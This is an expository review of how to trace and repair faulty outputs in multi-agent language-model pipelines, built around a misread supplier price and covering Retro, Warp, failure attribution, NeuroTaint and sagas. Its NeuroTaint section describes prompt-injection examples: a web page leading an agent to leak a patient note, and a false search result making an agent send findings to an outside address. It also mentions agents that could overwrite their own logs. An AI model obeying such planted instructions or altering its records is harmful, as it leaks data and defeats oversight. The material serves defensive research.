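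Rewinding took about ten minutes, and the replay ran only 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic, so replaying a full day of peak traffic would take more than 18 hours. The system replays everyone's requests, so much of this work is unnecessary if the mistake affected only a few mailboxes.

### Retro

Kim, Wang and colleagues describe Retro (2010) in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*. The system repairs a single Linux computer after a break-in, repeating only the work whose inputs have changed.

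During normal operation, Retro takes periodic snapshots of the files and records an action history graph. The graph contains data objects, such as files, and actor objects, such as running programs. It links each action to its actor and to the data it read and wrote, in the order everything happened. Retro also records what each action read, or a hash of it, so it can later tell whether an input has changed, whereas a reads-from graph shows only that a dependence exists.

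After an administrator identifies the action that started the trouble, the repair goes as follows:

1. Retro replaces the bad action with a harmless one, such as writing nothing, and restores the files it changed to an earlier snapshot.
2. It finds the earliest later action that read or wrote any of the objects under repair.
3. If the action's inputs are the same as before and Retro doesn't need it to rebuild a file, Retro skips it.
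4. Otherwise, Retro restores everything the action used to the right moment and runs it again. The objects it used join those under repair.
5. Retro repeats steps 2 to 4 until no actions are left to consider.

In Kim and colleagues' main example, an intruder, Eve, adds an account for herself to the password file. The administrator then adds an account for Alice, and Alice logs in. The login program reads the whole password file, so simple dependency marking would flag Alice's login and everything she did afterwards. Retro removes Eve's account, adds Alice's again, and reruns only the function that looks up Alice's entry. The function returns the same entry, so Retro leaves the rest of her session unchanged.

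This is selective re-execution, and it would also save the Reporter's work. Suppose the company replaces the recorded price of €1.20 with €12.00 and repairs the pipeline in the same way:

| Agent | Input before and after repair | Result before and after repair | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | €1.20; €12.00 | 5,000 units; 500 units | Check everything that used the quantity |
| Bookkeeper | 5,000 units at €1.20; 500 units at €12.00 | €6,000; €6,000 | Stop, because the result is the same |
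| Reporter | €6,000; €6,000 | Not rerun | Keep the report |
| Buyer | 5,000 units; 500 units | Order for 5,000; order for 500 | Deal with the supplier |

The Bookkeeper has to run again because both of its inputs have changed. But it reserves the same amount, so what the Reporter read hasn't changed.

This works only if the company supplies the correct price. Retro normally repairs a system as if the attack had never happened. If the company just deleted the €1.20, the Planner would have no price, and the Bookkeeper's reservation would probably disappear too.

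Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks and mistakes. Two were real attacks on a computer they had set up as bait, two were difficult cases they had designed, and six came from tests of an earlier system called Taser. Retro repaired six of the ten without human input. In two others, someone had to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and in the remaining two, people had to redo some of their work by hand.

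For the first four cases, Kim and colleagues also measured how much Retro would have repaired if it had followed every dependence without checking whether the inputs had changed. The counts below include programs, functions and files:

| Case | Objects repaired with the check | Objects repaired without it | Requests for human input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker changes a password | 7 | 724 | 1 |
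| Attacker removes log entries | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Eve adds accounts and tampers with a document tool | 190 | 874 | 1 |
| Attacker replaces the login program | 880 | 880 | 3 |

The check made little difference when the attack had few later effects, as with the log entries. It also didn't help when the attacker replaced the login program, because every later login actually depended on the replacement. Users would have had to repeat those sessions by hand, which Kim and colleagues admit would be impractical on a real system. They suggest the administrator could instead inspect the files from the sessions that Retro identified.

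Taser follows dependencies without rerunning anything. Under its strictest policy, it undid legitimate work in all six of its test cases. Its most permissive policy ignored many kinds of dependence and missed part of the attack in four of the six. Kim and colleagues report that Retro marked nothing falsely and missed no effects in any of the ten cases, but in each case they knew exactly where the attack had started.

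Recording everything slows a system down and takes a lot of storage. On a website for submitting conference papers, Retro added 35% to the running time and produced about 4 GB of logs per day. On workloads designed to be demanding, such as continuously rebuilding the Linux kernel, it added 89% to 127% and produced 100 to 150 GB per day. Using a second processor core reduced the slowdown to almost nothing for the conference site and to between 18% and 33% for the demanding workloads.

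Repair time depends mostly on how much has to change. Removing one unwanted line from a file took 0.3 seconds when the log contained little else, and only 4.7 seconds when the log was 10,000 times as large.

Retro can restore the computer it runs on but can't undo output that has already left it. If a program would now show a user different text, Retro emails the user a comparison of the old and new versions. If a program would now send different data over the network, the administrator can ignore the change, have Retro send the new data, or resolve the difference by hand. Resending is appropriate only when repeating a request does no harm. A second order for 500 units would leave the company with 5,500 on the way, so someone would have to deal with the supplier separately.

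### Repairing websites and connected services

With Retro, the administrator has to find the action that started the damage. *Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes Warp, a system for web applications that largely avoids this step. The administrator supplies a corrected version of the faulty program, and Warp uses it to rerun old requests that relied on the faulty code, compares the new results with the old ones and repairs whatever differs. This method, called retroactive patching, can remove the effects of attacks that nobody has noticed.

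Warp's database keeps old versions of its data, so a repair can roll back the affected parts and leave the rest alone. Warp also records what users did in their browsers. If an attacker adds a paragraph to a wiki page and a user later fixes a spelling mistake elsewhere on it, Warp can remove the paragraph and redo the spelling correction on the repaired page. Simply restoring the old page would lose the correction. Chandra and colleagues applied Warp to real software, including MediaWiki, the program behind Wikipedia.

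A person still has to make some decisions. If the user had edited the attacker's paragraph, for example, Warp would have no obvious place to repeat the edit. GUI Testing Wiki's *intrusion recovery for database backed web applications*, a set of notes on Warp, lists the need to resolve such conflicts manually as one of Warp's limitations. According to the notes, Warp also can't take back private data that an attacker has seen, though it can help find the affected users.

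Retroactive patching would be useful if the fault were in the Reader's code for extracting prices from supplier pages. The company could correct the code and run it on every page in the log to find all the prices the fault had changed, including this product's. Patching would be less useful if the fault were in the instructions to a language model, because new instructions might also change answers that were right.

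A repair may also have to reach computers that belong to somebody else. *Automated intrusion recovery for web applications*, an MIT thesis, extends repair from users of one application to other applications that an attack has reached. Aire (2013), a related system, does this for separate web services. The owners of such services can't be expected to stop and roll back together, and some services may be offline. Each service therefore repairs its own data and sends the others corrections to its earlier requests or replies, so that they can make their own repairs later.

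If the supplier supported this, the company could say that its earlier request for 5,000 units should have been for 500. The supplier's system could then correct its order, stock records and invoice. The supplier would have to run compatible software and accept the correction, which it might refuse if it had already shipped the goods. Until the supplier made the correction, the company's records would show 500 units and the supplier's 5,000, and both would have to handle the mismatch.

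### What these repairs depend on

All of these systems need a record that goes back far enough. Retro can't undo an attack after deleting the log of how it began. Kim and colleagues estimate that a 2 TB disk would hold about two weeks of logs from their most demanding workloads, or more than a year of logs from the conference site. Two weeks of logs would not have gone back far enough to cover the failure that stayed hidden longest in Wu's personal-assistant system.

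The record must also include every route by which a fault can spread. If an employee reads a figure on a screen and passes it on by phone, the log won't show the link. Retro assumes that attackers haven't altered its log or the core of the operating system. A company would also need to keep its agents from changing the log, even by accident.

Starting the repair in the wrong place can introduce new errors. Suppose the company notices the 5,000 units but not the wrong price, and blames the Planner. It corrects the quantity to 500 and reruns everything that used it. The Bookkeeper multiplies 500 by €1.20 and replaces its correct reservation of €6,000 with a wrong one of €600. This changes the Reporter's input, so the Reporter runs again and replaces a correct report with a wrong one.

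Selective re-execution, like log-based recovery, works best with repeatable programs, and even ordinary software isn't always repeatable. After Kim and colleagues removed Eve's account, rerunning the command that created Alice's would have given Alice a different user number, and Retro would have had to repeat her whole session. To avoid this, they changed the command to try her old number first.

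A language model could cause the same problem far more often. If the Mailer runs again and writes "new stock is on its way" instead of "stock is coming", an exact comparison will count the message as changed. Retro's repair could still be correct, but it would repeat more work than necessary, and someone might have to deal with a change that doesn't matter. Comparing meanings could avoid this, but too lenient a comparison would miss real differences, as Sherlock's word-based comparison might miss the one between €1.20 and €12.00.

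### When the fault is something that didn't happen

These repairs respond to an action that shouldn't have happened. Oldenburg, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed It For You*, call such a fault an error of commission, as distinct from an error of omission, where something necessary is missing. They found that errors of omission were nearly as common in large distributed systems.

One example is a storage system with a main computer and several backups. The main computer confirms that it has saved a customer's data as soon as the data arrives, before any backup has a copy. Usually the copies arrive a moment later. But if the main computer crashes first or the messages to the backups get lost, the customer has a confirmation for data that no working computer holds.

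A common way to find a fault is to compare the record of a failed run with that of a successful one. Here, the comparison shows that the copies never reached the backups, so a programmer might make the main computer send them again, but the new messages could also get lost. The main computer should have waited for a backup to reply before confirming. The comparison doesn't reveal this because the main computer didn't wait in the successful runs either, and Oldenburg and colleagues write that "there is no bad line or tainted data to point to".

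Nemo, a debugging program by Oldenburg and colleagues, uses a precise rule for what should happen: if a customer has received a confirmation, some working computer must have the data. Nemo compares the events that led to the confirmation with those needed to store the data, and can often suggest the missing step. In tests on six protocols, it either generated a repair or pointed to the cause. The program being debugged and the rule must be written in the same formal language, which is a demanding condition for agents that work from instructions in ordinary English.

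An omission is harder to trace when a whole message is missing than when a message is incomplete. Suppose the supplier's page says that the product needs refrigeration, and the Reader leaves this out of its message to the Planner. The company can add the missing sentence to that message and rerun whatever used it. But suppose the Reader should also have sent a separate message to an agent that books refrigerated storage, and never did. That agent has read nothing wrong, and the graph has no path to it from the Reader.

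Someone could still add the missing message and run the storage agent for the first time. Brown and Patterson's system lets an administrator add verbs to the recorded history before replay, and Retro can record new dependencies when a rerun program reads something it didn't read the first time. But with either system, someone must first know that a message was missing and what it should have contained.

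## How can the influence of a bad output be traced through language-model agents?

Retro could keep its repairs small because Kim and colleagues knew which action had started the damage and Retro had recorded what every program read. A company with language-model agents often lacks both that knowledge and such a record. When someone notices 5,000 units on order, the company has to trace the order back to the agent that made the mistake and trace the mistake forward to everything it influenced. A method that does one well may not help with the other.

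### Finding where the error began

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts read the logs and marked the decisive error in each. An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. In the restocking example, correcting either the Reader's €1.20 or the Planner's 5,000 units (to 500) would rescue the purchase, so the decisive error is the Reader's misreading, which came first.

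The labelling took each expert 23 to 31 hours, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same errors. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error (binary search). These are the results when GPT-4o didn't know the right answer to the original task:

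| Method | Right agent, generated systems | Right step, generated systems | Right agent, hand-built system | Right step, hand-built system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log identified the right agent about half the time. But on the generated systems, whose runs had at most ten steps, all three methods found the right step less often than guessing would. On the hand-built system, accuracy fell towards zero in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. The reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, gave broadly similar results.

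A rollback requires knowing which step introduced the error. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step. If the Reader looked up 40 prices that morning, knowing only that the Reader made the mistake leaves 40 lookups to check.

All three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built system's logs. The company could use that result to decide which agent to improve, but not how far to roll back a particular purchase.

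Newer methods have better reported results. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to turn each step into numbers, then uses a separate model to look for steps that break the pattern of the run. It reports clearly higher accuracy on Who&When, at lower cost, than methods that ask a language model directly. Much more training data is also available. According to *ReCast* (2026), Liu and colleagues built Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs, by injecting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. The origin of each failure is therefore known without anyone having to judge it from a log, though injected errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

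### Rolling back too little or too much

Suppose another agent, the Scout, chose the supplier before the Reader looked up the price. If the company wrongly blames the Planner, the rollback doesn't go back far enough, so the Planner restarts with €1.20 still in its context and calculates 5,000 units again. Blaming the Scout would remove the wrong price, but the Scout would have to repeat a choice that was fine and may choose a different supplier this time. If the Scout had also asked for a quotation, the supplier would receive a second request.

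Rolling back too little is usually worse than rolling back too far, because the error survives and the rerun is wasted. When the error's origin is uncertain, it makes sense to roll back to slightly before the suspected point, though it is hard to know how much earlier to go.

*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) traces errors using conformal prediction, a statistical method that outputs a set of candidates instead of a single guess. The user chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, for instance 80% of the time. The method also restricts the set to an unbroken range of steps, so that a system can roll back to the beginning of the range.

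Their simplest version, left filtration, starts with the whole run and removes steps from the beginning. A language model first gives each step a score for how likely it is to be the decisive error. The score of a range from step j to the last step ℓ is

g(j, ℓ) = (score of step j + … + score of step ℓ) / ℓ

The method keeps the longest range whose score is no higher than a threshold q̂. Suppose the five steps of a purchase are the Scout, the Reader, the Planner, the Bookkeeper and the Buyer, with made-up scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The range from the Planner onwards scores 0.6/5 = 0.12, and the range from the Reader onwards scores 1.2/5 = 0.24. With a threshold of 0.25, the method keeps everything from the Reader onwards, and the system rolls back to the right place. With a threshold of 0.15, it keeps only the steps from the Planner onwards, and the rollback is too short. (The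 whole run counts as infinitely high, so the method returns it only if the threshold is infinite too.)

Feng and colleagues set the threshold, q̂, using past failures whose decisive error is known. For each one, they calculate the score of the range that starts at the true error. With 99 past failures and a target of 80%, q̂ is the 80th smallest of the 99 scores. If the next failure comes from the same mix as the past ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted order, so it has an 80% chance of being among the 80 smallest of the 100 scores. In general, for n past failures and a target of 1 − α, the probability that the range contains the error is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

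This holds even if the language model's scores are worthless, but the ranges then have to be long. On Who&When, with GPT-4o-mini scoring the steps, left filtration removed only 12% of an average run at the 80% target, so a rollback would repeat nearly everything. Right filtration, which removes steps from the end, removed about 31%, because most errors in Who&When come early. That could save a person some reading, but it doesn't help with a rollback because the range still begins at step 1.

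Feng and colleagues tested rollback on school-level maths problems, using errors they had injected themselves. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to score the steps, and on its own it picked the right step 73% of the time. The system then restarted with a description of the failed attempt. Restarting from the beginning of the left-filtered range solved 77%, 68% and 75% of the problems in the sets with mostly early, middle and late errors, respectively. Restarting from the single most suspicious step solved 76%, 67% and 71%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that these differences are within the margin of error. In the sets with middle and late errors, restarting from the single step also went back far enough slightly more often (86% of the time, compared with 81% and 82% for the range), but without any guarantee.

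The guarantee would still help a company that can't train a good scorer, if it has enough labelled failures from the same pipeline. A new model or a new kind of task could change the mix of failures and make the old threshold unreliable. An 80% target also leaves one failure in five outside the range.

### Following dependencies back from the failure

A long log is hard to search partly because one mistake leads to others. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, examined 83 failed runs on simulated banking tasks from τ-bench. In 78 of them, the agent violated at least one required step. The first violation came a median of four required steps before the end, and as many as 26, and an average of 3.2 more violations followed it. Picking the last error, or the part of the log with the most errors, would therefore often find a consequence instead of the cause.

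AgentTether divides a run into units, each with a decision, an action and the response to that action. It builds a graph of these units by connecting two if information flowed from one to the other. Two detectors, one trained on normal runs, look for unusual parts of the graph. A language model turns their findings into a diagnosis with advice for the next attempt. AgentTether keeps a record of what earlier attempts fixed and can interrupt the agent if the agent starts to ignore the advice.

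Interrupting matters because agents soon stop following good advice. Zhao and colleagues checked 173 reruns in which the agent received the diagnosis only at the start. After five tool calls, 71% of the agents had not yet gone against it, and after 13 calls that share had fallen to about half.

With Qwen3.7-max, AgentTether repaired 49 of the 83 failed banking runs, whereas retrying alone repaired 22. With GPT-5.4, it repaired 56 of 86. These results measure whether a later attempt succeeds, not whether AgentTether identified the right step. Because AgentTether restarts the task from the beginning, it needs only advice that prevents the same mistake, whereas a rollback needs the exact step.

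### Why message logs flag too much

Once the company knows that the Reader's price was wrong, it has to find everything the price influenced. It can start with the message log, which records which agents received the price, which agents received messages from them afterwards, and so on. This is Lamport's happens-before relation. It gives only an upper bound on the influence, since an agent that received the price may have ignored it.

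With language-model agents, the bound can be very loose. A program's code shows which variables it reads and what it does with them, but a language model receives its whole context, and any part of that context may have affected any word of the answer. If five agents share one conversation, every action after the misreading, including the packaging order, comes from a context that contains the €1.20 figure.

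*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to record what agents do, distinguishes between using an input and depending on it, which logs tend not to separate. An action uses an input if the input was available to it, and depends on the input if the action would have been different without it. The program around an agent can log every use, but it can't log dependence directly, because dependence concerns a run that didn't happen. It has to be inferred, for instance by rerunning the step without the input.

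An agent's own explanation of what influenced it is unreliable. It may cite a document it didn't use, or act on a stored note without mentioning it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues class such explanations as "declared", the weakest kind of evidence, below links that a runtime recorded or that somebody inferred afterwards.

A log of messages can also miss some of the influence. If the Planner saves "this supplier is very cheap" in its memory and another agent reads that a week later, the log contains no link between the save and the read, so it no longer gives an upper bound on what the Planner's output affected.

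There are broadly three ways to decide which of the flagged actions the price really influenced:

| Method | What it does with the wrong price | Where it goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark everything | Flags every action that a chain of messages or tool calls connects to the price | Flags actions that ignored the price |
| Match content | Flags actions whose text resembles "€1.20" or the Reader's message | Misses "5,000 units", and flags other text on the same subject |
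| Remove the source | Flags actions that would change if the price were missing | Needs a rerun or a prediction for each action, and a model may change its answer anyway |

Matching works for a sentence that an agent copied or rephrased. It works badly for a calculation, because 5,000 can't be linked to 1.20 without knowing the budget. It also can't detect a price's influence when the price affects only a decision. For example, if purchases from suppliers with low prices go to a different warehouse, the delivery address depends on the €1.20 but contains no trace of it.

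### How NeuroTaint traces influence

NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues described in *Ghost in the Agent* (April 2026), combines all three methods. They designed it for security, to find out whether text from an attacker's web page or email affected what an agent did. It extends taint tracking, an older technique that labels untrusted data in a program and follows the labels from variable to variable.

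NeuroTaint calls a tool that may bring in untrusted content a source, and a tool that can cause harm, such as one that sends email or runs code, a sink. It divides influence into three classes:

- **Explicit content propagation** means that content from the source appears in the sink call, possibly in other words. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, a web page tells an agent to put a confidential patient note into a memo in polished language, and the agent does so without copying a sentence.
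- With **implicit control influence**, the source changes which tool the agent calls or how, but none of its content appears in the call. For example, a false search result says that all findings must go to an outside address before any code runs, and the agent sends them there.
- In **asynchronous provenance reuse**, the content passes through stored memory. An agent saves a financial forecast in one session and puts its figures in a report three days later.

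NeuroTaint connects sessions by building a graph of tool calls and memory operations. It saves labels identifying the original source with each item an agent stores, and restores those labels when an agent later retrieves the item. This establishes only that the source could have reached the later action.

The actual test comes when the log reaches a sink call. For every source that the graph connects to the call, NeuroTaint looks for visible content, starting with the cheapest check:

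1. It looks for a canary, a unique random code that it had attached to the source's text. If the code appears in the call, the text was copied.
2. It finds the longest sequence that the source and the call share in the same order, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 or more normally counts as a match.
3. It converts both texts into vectors that represent their meaning and measures how similar they are. The usual threshold is 0.60, rising to 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
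4. It splits a long source into short pieces and compares each piece, in case one relevant paragraph is buried in a long page.

If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint runs the counterfactual test. It replaces the source's text in the agent's history with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found." It then asks a language model whether the agent would still make the same call with the same arguments. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports implicit influence. If several sources reach the call, it replaces them one at a time.

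Cai and colleagues' published prompt has a judge predict what the agent would do, which takes less computation than running the agent again but is less direct. NeuroTaint's reported confidence is also just the judge's own estimate. Replacing sources one at a time can miss an influence if two sources contain the same information. If €1.20 appeared in both the Reader's message and a stored note, removing either would leave the other, and the judge could correctly answer that the order would stay the same.

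### How well it works

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. The source is supposed to influence the sink in half of the scenarios but not in the others. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini. The team ran each scenario five times and used the majority result.

The comparison system was FIDES, which Costa and colleagues designed to block forbidden flows while an agent runs. As Cai and colleagues describe it, FIDES treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of influence and doesn't check whether the source's content reached the sink. It therefore comes close to marking everything as influenced.

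| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influences found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision (share of flagged scenarios with real influence) | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall (share of real influences found) | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 (a single score combining precision and recall) | 0.928 | 0.522 |

NeuroTaint found all 75 influences that showed up as a canary (a planted marker), as shared wording or as one fragment of a long document. Of the 85 that survived only as similar meaning, NeuroTaint found 75 and FIDES found 40. Of the 40 that changed a decision without leaving any content, NeuroTaint found 37 and FIDES found 17. When the influence passed between sessions or agents, NeuroTaint found 28 of 30 cases and FIDES found 5.

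The comparison probably understates FIDES's performance somewhat. FIDES flagged nothing on four of the frameworks, which looks more like a problem with connecting it to them than a weakness of the method. Without those four, its recall would be 0.675 (108 out of 160), but its F1 would still be only about 0.58. NeuroTaint and FIDES scored almost the same on two older security benchmarks, where the task is to recognise unsafe behaviour. The large gap appears only on the benchmark that Cai and colleagues built around the three kinds of influence NeuroTaint is designed to detect.

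Of the 200 scenarios without influence, NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 in which the source and the final output merely covered the same topic, but only two of the other 186. These same-topic false alarms are a serious problem for a pipeline like the restocking one, where almost every message is about the same product and supplier.

Recall dropped to 0.547 when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents, partly because stronger models often refuse to follow an attacker's instructions. When that happens, the scenario's intended influence never occurs, but the benchmark still counts the scenario as missed.

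### From detection scores to repair

Finding 93.5% of the influences is a good result for a security team, but a repair needs to find every affected action, because missing even one can leave a mistaken order in place with a supplier. Suppose a wrong output affected 20 actions, and NeuroTaint found each one independently with probability 0.935. It would miss 20 × 0.065 = 1.3 actions on average, and its chance of finding all 20 would be 0.935²⁰, or about 26%.

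Real misses are probably not independent. If NeuroTaint loses track of a stored note, it may miss everything that relied on it. The average would then stay at 1.3, but complete lists and lists with large gaps would both be more likely.

False alarms would also make up a larger share of flagged actions in a real log, where most actions have nothing to do with the fault. Suppose the log contains 1,000 actions and the fault influenced 20. NeuroTaint's false alarm rate on TaintBench was 16 out of 200, or 8%. It would flag about 19 of the influenced actions and, at that false alarm rate, 78 of the others, so four in five flagged actions would need no repair. The false alarm rate could be much lower if the other actions are about different subjects, and much higher if they aren't.

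In the restocking error, the supplier's page was right, but the Reader misread it. NeuroTaint's default sources are all tools, so the company would have to add the Reader's output as a source. TaintBench contains planted attacks rather than honest mistakes, so it doesn't directly measure how well this would work.

The counterfactual test is also slightly unsuited to this purpose, because removing the price would flag the Bookkeeper's reservation, which the correct price would leave unchanged. The company should therefore supply the correct price instead of a neutral text, as in the repair modelled on Retro. The test would then clear the Bookkeeper and the Reporter but still flag the Buyer.

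Errors of omission are also a problem for NeuroTaint, because it starts from a sink call in the log. If the low price meant that nobody asked a manager for approval, the log contains no request for NeuroTaint to examine.

NeuroTaint audits a finished log, taking an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution in the tests. It reports a path from source to sink, but it doesn't restore files, rerun agents or cancel orders, and it doesn't judge whether an influence did any harm. To judge harm, Cai and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review the 203 scenarios NeuroTaint flagged and decide which contained an unsafe action. It picked out 179 of the 187 real influences and none of the 16 false alarms. A similar reviewer could sort the flagged purchases, but it would have to recognise a wrong quantity, which is often harder to spot than a leaked patient note.

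### Pipelines with declared inputs

Much of this tracing is necessary only because agents receive more than they need. *Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines* (Asthana, DeLuca and Patel, 2026) describes a system that restricts what each stage of a pipeline can read. Each stage declares its inputs in advance, and nothing else from the pipeline enters its context. The system adds a stage's output to a permanent store only if it matches a schema, which specifies the required fields and their types. Later stages read the output from the store by name.

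In the restocking pipeline, the declarations might look like this:

| Stage | Declared inputs | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reader | Supplier's page | Price |
| Planner | Price, budget | Quantity |
| Bookkeeper | Price, quantity | Reservation |
| Buyer | Quantity | Order |
| Packaging agent | Packaging budget | Packaging order |

To find what the price could have influenced, the company traces the named inputs from stage to stage. The Planner and the Bookkeeper read the price, the Buyer read the quantity, and the packaging agent read neither. How a model rephrased something no longer matters, because text can reach a stage only through a declared input. The result is still an upper bound, since a stage may not use every declared input, but it is much tighter than the bound a shared conversation would give.

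Asthana and colleagues tested the cost of recovering from a failure. One task was to find the cause of a fault in a computer cluster, using five stages, and the other was to debug a small program, using four. All versions used GPT-4 and ran ten times. The researchers simulated a failure by removing a required field from one stage's output, then counted the tokens needed to recover:

| Design | Cluster task, normal run | Cluster task, recovery | Debugging task, recovery |
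| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One large prompt | 904 | 904 | 703 |
| Separate stages that rerun everything after the failure | 2,553 | 1,632 | 933 |
| Declared inputs, rerunning only the failed stage | 2,716 | 436 | 460 |

On the cluster task, recovery with declared inputs used about half as many tokens as repeating the large prompt, but a normal run used three times as many. The design adds 1,812 tokens per run and saves 468 per failure, so each run would need almost four failures to break even. Without simulated failures, only 2 of 100 stage executions on this task produced invalid output. Saving tokens is therefore a weak reason to adopt the design, and a better one is that it shows what each stage read.

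The experiment also covers only the easiest kind of failure. A missing field breaks the schema, so the system detects it before any later stage reads the output. An incorrect price of €1.20 would pass because it is a valid number. If someone discovers the error an hour later, rerunning the Reader isn't enough, because every stage that depends on the price also has to run again or have its result checked. Asthana and colleagues' system lets a person correct a stored output and resume from there, but they didn't test this.

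The declarations help only if they cover every input. If the Buyer can also search the web or read a shared table through a tool, information can reach it through an undeclared route. Narrow inputs can also make it harder for agents to recover from upstream faults. In the experiment by Bu and colleagues, agents recovered far better when they could see the original problem as well as their predecessor's message. A Planner that receives only a price and a budget is easy to trace, but it cannot tell that the price is wrong. The company could declare the price list as an additional input, which would keep the record complete and let the Planner check the price against the list.

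### Tracing a fault through memory

An agent's memory is the hardest place to keep such records, because agents constantly rewrite it. Suppose the Reader saves "unit price €1.20" on Monday. That night, a program condenses the week's notes into a summary that lists the supplier as the cheapest available. On Friday, the Buyer reads the summary and orders a different product from the same supplier. If the company finds the error on Saturday and deletes Monday's note, the summary and the order remain, but nothing links them to the error any more.

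Wang, Zhang and colleagues define nine relations for recording a run. Five of them cover most of what a repair of this memory would need:

| Relation | Question for the repair | How the company could get the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derive | Which notes did an agent or program write from the wrong price? | Label each note with its sources when it is written, or compare contents later |
| Update | What did the memory contain before? | Keep every version of a note; otherwise someone has to infer which note replaced which |
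| Use | Which actions had the note in their context? | Log every retrieval |
| Depend on | Which of those actions would have been different? | Remove or correct the note and test again |
| Invalidate | Which notes should agents stop using? | Have someone with the authority to decide mark them, with a date |

In this scheme, an invalidated note stays in the store, marked as no longer usable. Agents can skip it, and the company can still look up which agents used it before Saturday. An agent that has already copied the price into its own context won't notice the mark, so the company also needs the record of retrievals to find that agent.

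The relations must stay separate because they justify different repairs. The Friday order used the summary, and if the Buyer chose the supplier for its low price, the order also depended on it. But the order might still have been right if the supplier really was the cheapest for that product. The log can show only whether the Buyer read the summary.

NeuroTaint already stores source labels with each note, which covers part of the first row. Of the frameworks tested, it performed worst on Mem0, a widely used memory system, where it found 7 of 10 influences. Ten scenarios are too few to conclude much, but a weakness here would matter because a company is most likely to discover a fault late when it passes through memory.

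Wang, Zhang and colleagues catalogued benchmarks for tracing agents and found none that covers the whole chain from the original evidence through memory and tools to the final action. They also found little sign that existing tools protect their logs against later changes. Without that protection, the agent that misread the price could also overwrite the record of what it read, if it can write to the storage that holds its log.

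## What can be done about actions that cannot be erased?

Suppose the company has a complete record and can trace everything the wrong price influenced. The record includes an order that the supplier has accepted and a message that customers have read. Restoring the company's own data changes neither, so the company has to compensate with further actions.

### Sagas

The best-known way to organise compensation is the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed in *SAGAS* for database transactions that run for hours and delay shorter ones by holding data they need. A saga splits a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones and lets other transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

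Each transaction Tᵢ in the saga has a compensation Cᵢ. If everything works, the database runs

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

If Tⱼ₊₁ fails, the database runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to travel. An agent books a flight to Berlin, a hotel there and then a train to Cologne. If the train booking fails, the saga cancels the hotel and then the flight.

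Every step takes effect as soon as it is complete, so others can see the hotel booking before anyone knows whether the trip will go ahead. Marking a step as provisional reduces the confusion this causes. In *Managing data consistency in a microservice architecture using Sagas* (2019), a guide for software developers, one service creates an order as "pending", another tries to reserve the customer's credit, and the first then approves or rejects the order. The rejection is the compensation, and it leaves the order on record instead of deleting it.

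A saga normally starts compensating when a later step fails. In the restocking pipeline, every step succeeded, even though the first produced a wrong result, so an ordinary saga would have finished without running any compensations. Somebody has to start the compensation from outside the saga and decide how far back it should go. The company still wants 500 units, so it has to either compensate and then run the purchase again with the right price, or find a compensation that turns the wrong order into the right one.

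*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) describes database transactions that were "committed erroneously", meaning that the system detected no problem but somebody later discovered an outside reason to reverse them.

### When compensation restores what would have happened

Ideally, compensation would leave everything as if the faulty action had never taken place. Korth and colleagues turn this into a test. Let T be the faulty transaction, CT its compensation and dep(T) the transactions that read what T wrote. Starting from a state S, let X(S) be the final state after T, dep(T) and CT have all run, and let Y(S) be the final state after the dependent transactions have run without T or CT. The compensation is sound if, for some such run,

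X(S) = Y(S)

If no other transaction has read T's data, CT is an ordinary undo. Korth and colleagues prove that otherwise the compensation is sound if each of its operations commutes with each operation of the dependent transactions, meaning the two operations give the same result in either order, as additions and subtractions do.

Their example of an airline shows how a decision in between can prevent this. A flight has 100 seats.

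| Event | Reserved seats | Rejected requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 95 | 10 |
| T reserves 5 seats | 100 | 10 |
| Another customer asks for 3 seats | 100 | 11 |
| CT cancels the 5 seats | 95 | 11 |
| Result if T had never run | 98 | 10 |

The compensation removed exactly what T added, but the airline turned a customer away and has three more empty seats than it would have had without T. Korth and colleagues call this result unsound but acceptable. It may not be acceptable to the customer, who saw a full flight and may have booked with another airline.

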